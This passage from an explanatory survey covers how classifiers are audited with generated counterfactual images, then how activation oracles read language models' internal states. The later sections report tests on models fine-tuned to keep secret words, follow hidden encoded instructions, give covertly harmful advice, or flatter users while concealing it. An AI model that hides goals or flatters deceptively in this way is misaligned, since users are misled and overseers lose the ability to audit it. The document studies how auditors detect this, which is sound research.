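Without the classifier, the retina generator drew only healthy eyes, so it could not have shown an auditor any sign of disease. The face generator could draw features such as glasses and wrinkles without the classifier, presumably because it has to draw them anyway to make a face look real.

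However, the classifier term rewards any detail that reproduces the classifier's output, whether or not a person can see it. In a user study, people who had seen two examples of an edit to images of cats and dogs picked out another example of it 93% of the time, compared with 65% for an earlier method. The edits therefore look consistent from image to image, but the visible part of an edit may not be what changed the classifier's output. Google Research's *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* describes a later use of the method to audit classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays.

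### Redrawing an image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models are now the dominant approach, according to *MaskDiME* (2026). The first of these methods was DiME, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, built to explain classifiers of faces. DiME adds a moderate amount of noise to the original image, which erases fine detail and keeps the coarse layout. As the diffusion model removes the noise, DiME finishes the denoising provisionally at each step *t* to get a clean image *x*_t, and computes

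loss = *λ*_c *L*_class(*f*(*x*_t), *y*′) + *λ*_p *L*_perc(*x*_t, *x*)

The first term is high if the classifier does not give the requested label, and the second is high if the image no longer resembles the original. DiME pushes the next denoising step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the finished image does not change the classifier's decision, DiME raises *λ*_c and starts again. One explanation takes about 1,800 runs of the diffusion model.

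DiME has to give the classifier a clean image because ordinary classifiers aren't trained on noisy ones. In a test on a small set of faces, DiME reversed the classifier's decision 97.9% of the time. When Jeanneret and colleagues applied the classifier to the noisy image instead, the figure fell to 19.7%.

When the diffusion model ran without guidance from the classifier, 8.6% of the decisions still changed. Noising and redrawing the face was enough to change them. An auditor can run the same control. An edit that also appears in unguided redrawings is more likely to come from the diffusion model's prior than from the classifier.

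### When two attributes change together

Suppose a classifier scores skin lesions using only the hair around them. Its melanoma score is 0.9 − 0.8*h*, where *h* runs from 0 for bare skin to 1 for very hairy skin, and it predicts melanoma when the score is above 0.5. In the generator's training photographs, lesions on hairy skin are usually pale. The discriminator would rate a dark lesion on hairy skin as less realistic, so the generator lightens the lesion whenever it adds hair.

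The auditor starts with an image of a dark lesion on nearly bare skin and asks for a benign counterfactual. The first two rows of the table are the images the auditor sees.

| Image | Hair | Lesion darkness | Melanoma score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Original with a paler lesion only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| Original with more hair only | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

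A dermatologist knows that dark lesions are suspicious, and would probably attribute the change in the classifier's output to colour. That explanation is plausible, but the last two rows show that it is not faithful. The dermatologist cannot tell from the counterfactual alone which of the two attributes was responsible.

Real generators change several attributes at once. When DiME changed whether a person was smiling, an average of 3.7 of the 40 labelled facial attributes changed, according to a second classifier that judged the images. Researchers often treat a low count as a sign of quality. Jeanneret and colleagues object that a classifier may really use several correlated attributes, and a method that exposes all of them would get a worse score than one that changes only the smile. They propose comparing how attributes change together in the counterfactuals with how they occur together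 in the dataset:

correlation difference = Σ |*c*_qa − *c*′_qa|, summed over all attributes *a*

Here *c*_qa is the correlation between the target attribute *q* and attribute *a* in the dataset's labels, and *c*′_qa is the correlation between their changes in the counterfactuals. DiME scored 2.30 on this measure, barely better than an older method's 2.36. But the measure has the opposite weakness, because the generator in the lesion example would score well for reproducing the link between hair and colour, although the classifier ignores colour.

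In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) traced one cause of entanglement to the design of Progressive Exaggeration. They trained a classifier on ordinary images of skin lesions, then added a red dot to the corner of every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The classifier was unlikely to depend on a dot that was absent from its training images, but the generator changed the dot along with the lesion.

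The original discriminator compares an altered image with real images that receive the same classifier output. Real images with a high melanoma score mostly had a dot, so an altered image with a high score needed one too to look convincing. DeGrave and colleagues changed the discriminator so that it judges only whether an image looks real, and the new generator did not change the dot. This removes one cause of irrelevant changes, but requiring realism can still make attributes change together, as in the lesion example. A small dot is also much easier to copy unchanged than the colour of a lesion or the lighting of a photograph.

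### Cues that the generator cannot draw

If the classifier depends on a feature the generator can't produce, the counterfactual has to reach the requested label by changing something else, or it fails. The original generator for Progressive Exaggeration did not reproduce fine hairs, so an auditor using it on the made-up lesion classifier would never see the only attribute that affects its output. DeGrave and colleagues replaced that generator with a design that draws hair, and found that hair influenced some of the classifiers they audited.

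DiME redraws hands and pendants inexactly, so a changed pendant may mean that the classifier responds to jewellery, or only that the diffusion model could not copy the original.

Methods commonly report results only for images whose label changed, so they leave out cases where the generator could not draw the relevant cue. An auditor who keeps the failed counterfactuals can look for something they have in common.

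### Findings that the generator invents

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed how easily a generator can add or remove a tumour. Its models translated one type of brain scan (Flair) into another (T1) and did not explain classifiers, but they used the same kinds of loss as many counterfactual methods.

Cohen and colleagues started with 1,700 scan slices, half of them with tumours, and held back 300 for testing. They compared three kinds of model and trained each 11 times, varying the share of target images with tumours from 0% to 100%. They then used a separate classifier, which was 80% accurate, to detect tumours in the translated test images.

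CycleGAN, which learns from unpaired images, was the most sensitive to the training mix. Its translations of the same test scans showed more tumours when its target training images contained more, and it removed tumours when every target image was healthy. A conditional GAN trained on matched pairs gave more stable results, although tumours still grew or shrank with the mix. A model trained only to minimise the error at each pixel had the least bias, but it failed on tumours if its training images contained none.

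CycleGAN's loss should discourage this, because a second generator must turn the translation back into the original scan, and a tumour that disappears should cause a large error. But the first generator can encode the tumour in details that a person would not notice, and the second can recover it from them. Progressive Exaggeration also trains its generator to restore the original from the altered image, but for the same reason, a successful restoration does not guarantee that the altered image shows everything faithfully.

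If an auditor's generator learned from photographs in which most malignant lesions are bleeding, it may add blood to every malignant counterfactual, even if the classifier ignores blood. DeGrave and colleagues compare a malignant counterfactual with a benign one made from the same original. This excludes changes that the generator makes to both images, but it would not exclude the blood, which appears only in the malignant one.

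### Invisible changes that do the work

A classifier can also respond to changes too small to see. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 numbers. A hypothetical classifier might compute the log-odds of melanoma as a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights that average 0.001 in absolute value. Shifting each number by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the log-odds would reduce them by about 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1.5. The probability of melanoma would fall from 0.60 to 0.25, and the image would look the same.

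If the counterfactual also lightens the lesion, the log-odds fall by another 0.1 and the probability drops to 0.23. Lightening the lesion alone would have left the probability at 0.58, still above the threshold. The auditor sees a paler lesion and a new label, and attributes the whole effect to the colour.

When Augustin and colleagues guided a diffusion model with an ordinary ImageNet classifier, one picture hardly changed even though the classifier's label went from ladybird to weevil with 99% confidence. They therefore added a second classifier, trained to resist such tiny changes. Its gradient (the direction in which the image has to change to raise the classifier's score) corresponds to visible features. Their method rotates this gradient until it lies within a fixed angle of the gradient of the classifier being explained, then changes the image in the resulting direction.

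If the angle is 30° and the two gradients start more than 30° apart, each step of length 1 has a component of 0.87 along the target classifier's gradient and 0.5 at right angles to it. The perpendicular component comes from the auxiliary robust classifier. In a small step, it leaves the target classifier's score almost unchanged, but it may be the part the auditor sees. Consistent with this, Farid and colleagues found that the auxiliary classifier confounded the counterfactuals.

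One method filters the target classifier's gradient instead of relying on a second classifier. For each patch of the image, it compares that gradient with the direction in which the diffusion model would change the image to make it look more like the requested class. If the two directions differ too much, the method ignores the gradient in that patch. This removes much of the invisible noise, but it could also hide a real shortcut. If a classifier treats rulers as evidence of melanoma but the diffusion model does not associate the two, the filter could discard the gradient in patches where the classifier responds to a ruler.

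### An audit of five dermatology classifiers

The fullest use of counterfactuals in an audit is the study by DeGrave and colleagues. *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it in December 2023 under the title *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). The researchers examined five systems on one task, telling melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them:

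- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of a competition-winning classifier

They trained ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two datasets. One dataset contained dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, and the other contained ordinary clinical photographs. For each original image, the generator produced one version that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant.

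Two board-certified dermatologists first rejected images with visible flaws. The researchers kept an original only if its counterfactuals passed for all five classifiers, so that all five could be compared on the same cases. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical originals, which gave 960 pairs of counterfactuals across the five classifiers. The dermatologists examined the pairs independently, in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair belonged to or which image it had classified as malignant. They recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and every attribute that differed. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list to speed up the rest, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the full set would take one person about 24 hours.

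| Attribute | Direction in which it moved the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards melanoma |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma in clinical ones |
| More textured surrounding skin | Towards benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |
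| Pinker image | Towards benign for DeepDerm, towards melanoma for Scanoma |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma in clinical photographs |

Darker lesions ranked first for every classifier except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, a type it had never seen in training. Dermatologists also treat darker lesions as a warning sign. The attributes of the surrounding skin are more worrying, because the researchers found no dermatological literature that establishes hair, skin texture or a pink tint as common signs for telling melanomas from their look-alikes. In one case, Scanoma called a benign lesion a melanoma partly because the skin around it lacked prominent grooves.

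The hair example also shows why an auditor should record the direction of an effect. In Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author of the study, suggested that a training set with many melanomas on hairy skin might have led a classifier to associate hair with melanoma. In the dermoscopic images, hair usually had the opposite effect.

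DeGrave and colleagues then checked one attribute, pink tint, without a generator. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 real dermoscopic images with a standard formula and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, in line with the counterfactuals. The largest average shift was 0.17, for DeepDerm. This is strong evidence that the tint itself affects the predictions, because the formula changes only colour. No comparable tool existed for most of the other attributes, such as irregular pigment networks, so the evidence for those still depends on the generators.

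Darker surrounding skin is the finding with the most serious implications, but it is also the hardest to interpret. It was the second most frequent difference in the clinical photographs and was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which had trained only on images of light skin. The classifiers could be responding to skin tone itself, or to lighting or camera settings, which the generators may not separate from skin tone. DeGrave and colleagues consider both explanations concerning because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

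The frequency of an attribute is also only a rough guide to its importance, because frequency depends on how many images the attribute applies to, how readily the generator changes it and how easily a dermatologist notices it. A subtle change with a large effect on the classifier could appear near the bottom of the list, or not at all. The researchers retrained one generator and got the same key differences, so those differences are not an accident of a single training run. But the new generator had the same design and training data, so it would probably share any bias that came from them.

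### Generated faces as a test of bias

Generated images can also show whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. In Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues' *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), the auditors choose in advance which attributes to change and produce the images without using the classifier. This rules out edits that exploit invisible weaknesses of the classifier, but the auditors can find only the biases they thought to test for.

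The study examined two classifiers that label faces as male or female. On photographs of members of parliament from several countries, both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups, as an earlier study had found for commercial systems. However, hair length and skin colour were correlated in these photographs, with almost no light-skinned women having short hair, so either attribute could have caused the errors.

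To vary attributes such as age, skin colour and hair length separately, Balakrishnan and colleagues had people rate 5,000 generated faces for each attribute. They did not use a classifier because its biases would have entered the method. From the ratings, they fitted a direction in the generator's code space for each attribute. Moving along the direction for hair length also made faces look more masculine or feminine, so they made each direction perpendicular to all the others.

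With two attributes, the calculation is short. Let the direction for hair be **n**₁ = (1, 0) and the one for gender be **n**₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The adjusted direction for hair is

**v** = **n**₁ − (**n**₁ · **n**₂) **n**₂ = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The product **v** · **n**₂ is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0, so moving along **v** changes the estimate of hair length but not the estimate of gender.

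The researchers generated 1,000 sets of eight faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. The adjustment did not remove every unwanted change, because attributes do not follow perfectly straight directions. For example, the generator sometimes added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Five people therefore rated every attribute of every face, and the analysis used their ratings instead of the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. Including the ratings of the first 5,000 faces, the researchers collected about 520,000 annotations in roughly ten hours. They then removed faces that were unrealistic or ambiguous and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

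A regression then separated the effects:

error = *β*₀ + *β*₁(long hair) + *β*₂(beard) + … + noise

They used logistic regression, which suits errors between 0 and 1. In a made-up case, long hair raises the error rate for men by 10 percentage points, a beard lowers it by 8, and the generator adds a beard to half of the men whose hair it lengthens. A direct comparison gives an increase of 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 6 points. Once the annotators record the beards, the regression can recover the full 10-point effect of long hair.

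In the actual study, facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects on errors, while the effect of skin colour was negligible. To fix the classifiers, a developer relying on the parliament photographs might add more dark-skinned women to the training data, whereas one relying on the generated faces might add short-haired women and long-haired men of all skin colours.

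The correction works only for attributes that the annotators rate. After collecting the ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the generator tended to add earrings when it made a dark-skinned face look female. A classifier could use the earrings to label those faces correctly, which would hide part of a real disadvantage for dark-skinned women. The finding that skin colour has a negligible effect is therefore less certain than the finding about hair length. It also covers only two research classifiers, not the commercial systems in the earlier study. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) later extended the approach to systems that decide whether two photographs show the same person, using 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 annotations.

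### Checking a counterfactual

The most direct check is to apply each edit alone, as in the last two rows of the lesion table. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends that each counterfactual change a single concept where possible, and that a set of counterfactuals together reveal all the relevant concepts. An auditor can paste the paler lesion into the original photograph, or paint in the hair. If neither edit changes the label but both together do, the classifier may combine the two attributes. If both together also leave the label unchanged, something invisible in the counterfactual is probably responsible.

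Pasting can leave an unnatural edge that affects the classifier, so real images are a useful second test. For hair, an auditor could photograph the same lesions before and after shaving the skin. Without such pairs, the auditor has to compare different people, whose attributes may be correlated, as they were in the parliament photographs. A result that holds in both real and generated images is more convincing because a correlation in the photographs and a fault in the generator would have to mislead the auditor in the same direction.

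Comparing several generators helps most when they differ in training data as well as in design. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) compares a GAN and a diffusion model with a method that draws on regions of real images that the classifier labels positive. All three had access to the same training data, which makes the comparison fair. But if pale lesions and hair tend to appear together in those images, every generator trained on them may learn the same correlation.

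Testing the counterfactuals on other classifiers is a weaker check. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, three independent classifiers responded to altered images of tumour tissue in the same direction as the classifier under study, so the edits probably contain real signs of the target class and are not just noise tailored to one model. But in the lesion example, classifiers that rely on lesion colour would agree with the counterfactual even though the audited classifier uses only hair.

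### Tests with a known answer

An auditor can judge a method better if researchers already know which features the classifier uses. Such cases are rare, and *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations focused on small changes and good image quality. The counterfactual in the lesion example could do well on both measures.

Recent studies plant a shortcut and check whether the explanation method finds it. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests classifiers that read an image together with text. In one dataset of 2,182 chest X-ray studies, a hospital marker appears in 6% of cases (about 131) as a sign of the label "abnormal". The trained classifier is 98.6% accurate, so its accuracy does not reveal the shortcut. The evaluation takes cases where the classifier follows the marker against the other evidence, and measures whether the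 method flags them and how closely the highlighted region overlaps the marker.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a less obvious shortcut. The researchers trained classifiers to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on data in which the diagnosis was correlated with the X-ray's view. They then generated a version of each X-ray from the other view and checked whether the prediction changed. Under the strongest bias, the change rate was 0.593. Adding such images to the training data reduced it to 0.115.

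The method depends on a causal assumption that ordinary data cannot test and that real data probably violate. The second figure is also somewhat circular, because the same kind of generated image serves as both the treatment and the test. The classifier may have learned to ignore generated changes in view more thoroughly than real ones. An auditor could check this with patients who had X-rays from both views.

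A hospital marker has a definite location, and even the view of an X-ray is a single labelled property. Several of the questionable attributes in the dermatology audit, such as skin texture and a pink tint, extend over the whole image and vary by degree. A method that reliably finds planted markers could still miss these, or attribute their effect to another feature that changed with them.

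## Language models that answer questions about another model's activations

An image can show an auditor a hospital marker or a dark lesion, but not a secret that a language model is keeping. A verbalizer can describe such a secret because it writes sentences. The earliest verbalizers in this research are ordinary language models with no training for this task. The auditor gives the verbalizer a prompt containing a placeholder and puts an activation from the target model in the placeholder's position.

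### Putting an activation in place of a word

This works because the verbalizer also represents each word of its prompt as a list of numbers. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, run the target model on some text and record an activation *h*. They then run the verbalizer on a different prompt, such as "The capital of X is" or "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer, they overwrite the verbalizer's own list *r* at the position of X:

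*r* ← *f*(*h*)

The function *f* can leave *h* unchanged when the two models are the same, and it translates *h* from one model to the other when they differ. The verbalizer then continues the prompt as usual. If *h* comes from the word "France", the continuation should be "Paris".

Reading a model's activations at one word, layer by layer, shows how the model works out what a name refers to. At the last word of "Alexander the Great", the verbalizer described first Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. Patchscopes, which used no training data, beat linear probes on six of twelve tests of factual and commonsense knowledge and did about as well on five of the other six.

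The verbalizer never receives the original text, so information from that text can reach the answer only through the activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the insertion can add information that the activation did not contain. In the France example, the activation might carry only the country's name, and the verbalizer could supply the capital.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, use a similar method. They ask a model to summarise a message, but replace the message with the activation. They noticed that the model often keeps writing after it has described the activation. From an activation that holds only the name of a mountain, it might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". To find the added words, they score each word *t* by how much the activation raises its probability:

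relevancy = *p*(*t* | prompt, earlier words, *h*) − *p*(*t* | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose the activation raises the probability of "Everest" from 0.01 to 0.80, a score of 0.79, and that of "tourist" from 0.30 to 0.32, a score of 0.02. "Tourist" scores low because the earlier words already made it likely. But a high score doesn't show what the activation contained. In the example of France, "Paris" would score highly even if the activation represented only the country and the verbalizer supplied the capital, because the verbalizer would not have written "Paris" without that activation.

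### Training on questions and answers

An untrained verbalizer has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues introduced in 2024, solves this problem by training the verbalizer on such activations. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a commercial language model first writes a prompt designed to put a known property into the target model's activations, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. It also writes a question about the property and the right answer. Researchers give the prompt to the target model, then train the verbalizer to produce the answer from the resulting activations and the question.

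The correct answers used in training come from the prompt, and nobody checks whether the activation still contains them. If it doesn't, training rewards good guesses. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) suspect that this encourages hallucination.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on a wider mix of tasks so that an auditor could ask them anything. They call the result an activation oracle. It starts as a copy of the target model and receives an adapter, a small set of extra trained weights. Instead of overwriting the list *r* at a placeholder, they add the activation *v* to it, rescaled to the same length:

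*r*′ = *r* + ‖*r*‖ *v*/‖*v*‖

If *r* is (3, 4), which has length 5, an activation of (0, 20) gives *r*′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9), and so does an activation of (0, 2). The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length, so it cannot detect anything that the target model encodes only in that length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. Some were LatentQA questions about the target model's instructions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment was positive. In the rest, the oracle predicted up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones the activations came from. This task needs no labeled answers, so researchers can produce examples from any text.

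### Secret words and hidden goals

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something. In the Taboo test, 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word but never wrote it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, a Llama model followed an encoded instruction without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. According to Anthropic's summary, the best results on this second test came from prompting the target model until it revealed the instruction.

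The results on hidden goals are more modest. The researchers fine-tuned six models to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage people to take risks in extreme sports. They gave the oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after this training, and an AI agent used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. The agent averaged 2 out of 5, about the same as when it used an earlier method that needed tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the subject of the training, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Only one of the six models misbehaved outside its subject, so higher scores may not have been possible.

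The Taboo result is good evidence that an oracle can read activations. The secret word does not appear in the text, and the oracle is a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, so it hasn't learned the word either. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, point out that an oracle without activations would receive the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most one time in 20. When they had the released Gemma oracle choose from a list of the 20 words, it was right 59% of the time.

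Few questions in a real audit have this protection. The oracle may recover the input text from the activations and answer from it, use its own knowledge of the world, or pick up a cue from the question.

### Answers from the recovered input text

Papers on activation oracles call the first of these text inversion. Li and colleagues tested how much of a verbalizer's success text inversion could explain. They compared a LatentQA verbalizer and Patchscopes with a text-only baseline on a benchmark from earlier work, which has questions such as which currency a country uses. The baseline was the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, given the input text and the question but no activations.

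| Question | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

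The trained verbalizer was significantly better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes and significantly worse on dishes. Patchscopes did badly even though an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of several outputs, one for each layer of the verbalizer. With Ministral 8B, another open model, the averages were 0.61, 0.27 and 0.68.

An auditor's verbalizer has only the activations, so Li and colleagues also checked whether activations retain enough of the input text to answer the questions. They trained an inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the input from activations at layer 15. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the reconstructed text. When the inversion model had the activations of every token, the answers were correct 64% of the time on average, the same as for the trained verbalizer. With a single activation, about 30%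 of the answers were correct using the best inversion model, compared with about 10% for Patchscopes when it was also limited to one layer and one output.

These results show that the benchmark does not distinguish reading the target model's knowledge from reading its prompt. The verbalizer may still have used information in the activations other than the text. Bauer and colleagues note that when the baseline is the same model as the target, it can compute the same activations itself as it reads the text. If the verbalizer and this baseline tie, the auditor could have learned as much by giving the transcript to an ordinary copy of the model. The verbalizer may be useful for finding out whether a particular activation holds a fact, or for studying a target model that differs from the copy.

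### Answers from the verbalizer's own knowledge

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people, each with six attributes, including a home country and a favourite food. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people, then asked the verbalizer about the attributes. In the first version of the biographies, each person's attributes were typical for their name. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people, and the third replaced names and attributes with made-up words. The table gives the range of accuracy over the six attributes.

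| Facts | Which model had learned them | Trained verbalizer | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical for the name | Target only | 0.01 to 0.72 | 0.00 to 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Target only | 0.00 to 0.08 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| Made-up words | Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Made-up words | Both | 0.15 to 0.33 | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Made-up words | Verbalizer only | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.50 |

The trained verbalizer named the right country for 72% of the people when the facts fitted the names, but for only 3% after the shuffle. The target model had learned the facts in both cases. After the shuffle, the verbalizer's answers matched the original facts more often than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it evidently relied more on its prior about names than on any information it could read from the activations.

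The last row covers the case from the opening section, in which the verbalizer made up answers from knowledge that the target model lacked. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero. This one may have guessed some answers from a short list of invented words, but it had also learned that list in its own training.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their own set of invented people and got a better result. An untrained verbalizer was right about 5% of the time, oracles built on open models about 14%, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 35%. The prompt contained only a name and the oracle had never learned the facts, so it must have read some of them from the activations. The target models' own knowledge was fragile. They answered over 80% of open questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so some of the oracles' failures may reflect facts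 that were hardly present in the activations. A wider training mix seems to help, but the oracles built on open models were still wrong about 86% of the time, which makes them unreliable for finding out what a target model knows about a person.

A verbalizer can also draw conclusions that the target model never drew. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that has noticed several things about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict users' backgrounds might put the clues together itself and report that the target model thinks the user is Irish. Every clue came from the activation, so neither a check of the facts nor the relevancy score from *SelfIE* would expose the error.

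### Answers from a cue in the question

The wording of a question can influence the oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss the model that answered English prompts in Russian. If an auditor had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle could have said yes because the question made that plausible. Text that mentions Russian without being asked about it is stronger evidence. The auditor would also have needed to suspect that Russian was relevant before asking the question.

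Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question moved the oracles' scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. One rewording changed "Why did the assistant answer with this?" to "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?", which gives the oracle an explanation to accept or reject. In one case about bypassing electronic locks, an oracle confidently explained that users choose a certain code because it is memorable, which had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

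A single word in the question can act as a cue. In the Taboo test, Torrielli and colleagues found that nearly all wrong answers named none of the 20 secret words. The oracles often wrote "secret", a word from the question. When the researchers had the oracles choose from the list for those same failures, the oracles picked the right word in about a third to a half of cases. Generic words had taken probability from the right answer, so a wrong free-text answer does not mean that the oracle found nothing.

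### Vague and invented answers on safety tasks

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the publicly released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models on problems closer to an auditor's work. About half of the free-text answers were too generic to check, and when the researchers pressed for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. An oracle can also produce a convincing answer by paraphrasing the text around the activation, because most of its training consists of predicting nearby tokens.

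The researchers therefore designed three tasks in which the nearby text gives nothing away, and the oracles did no better, or hardly better, than chance on all of them:

- **Arithmetic.** The oracle had to predict the target model's answer before the model wrote it. It gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was.
- **Flattery.** The target model had changed its answer to suit the user and then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell this reasoning from honest reasoning.
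- **Missing information.** The target model was working on a puzzle that lacked a key fact, and the oracle could not identify what confused it.

The oracle's arithmetic answers look like samples from its prior. The oracles did better at explaining why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. But when the researchers edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, the correct answers mostly repeated keywords from just before the activation. On topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle's answers mostly reflected its own knowledge, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' results.

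The oracles did detect small artificial changes to a model's activations before the changes affected its text. They also chose fairly well among several plausible reasons for a change of course. Jakkli and colleagues think the weaknesses can be fixed.

Part of the poor score on flattery may come from how the researchers read the answers. Bauer and colleagues found that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. Suppose an oracle gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 for every flattering answer and 0.1 for every honest one. On a balanced test, it always says "No" and is right half the time, although its probabilities separate the two groups perfectly. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures this separation. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a flattery test of their own,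 Bauer and colleagues measured an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83 for the original oracle. To use that signal, an auditor needs labelled examples to choose a threshold, which in the example above would lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

### Repairs and a test suite

Bauer and colleagues made four changes to the training:

- They replaced the LatentQA questions. A language model now splits the target model's written reasoning in two and asks about the second part. It chooses questions that are hard to answer from the text of the first part but that the activations might answer.
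- The oracle receives activations from five neighbouring layers instead of one.
- The text for the prediction task comes from the target model's own reasoning instead of web pages.
- The inserted activation is twice as strong.

They measured the effect with AObench, a set of tests that includes Taboo and the tasks on arithmetic, flattery and missing information. One test checks whether the oracle's answers differ when it is given activations for the same words taken from different contexts. An oracle that only recovers the words would give the same answer each time.

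The overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, on a scale where guessing scores 0. The new questions accounted for the largest single gain. The score for specificity rose from 0.076 to 0.205, and a combined score for avoiding hallucination rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the capability gains marginal and say that the oracles hallucinate frequently. They also warn that the language models grading open answers are unreliable.

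Giving the oracle more activations also helped. When explaining why a Qwen model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. It matched a text-only baseline at about 20 tokens and beat it at 50, so on this task an oracle gave an auditor more information than the transcript did.

Another remedy, which needs no new training, is for the auditor to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo, 94.3% of the kept answers were correct, compared with 46.6% of all answers, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, and discard about 280 other correct answers.

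### How well an oracle's confidence matches its accuracy

An auditor who keeps only confident answers needs to know what the confidence means. An oracle is calibrated if answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Torrielli and colleagues measured the calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands of confidence:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|

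They tested four oracles on Taboo, with 6,000 questions for each method. The table shows the two that Karvonen and colleagues had released.

| Source of the confidence | Error, Qwen3-8B | AUC, Qwen3-8B | Error, Gemma-2-9B | AUC, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the written answer | 0.255 | 0.840 | 0.037 | 0.666 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.057 | 0.829 | 0.177 | 0.724 |
| A number the oracle writes when asked | 0.582 | 0.516 | 0.783 | 0.500 |
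| Choice from the list of 20 words | 0.078 | 0.940 | 0.090 | 0.922 |

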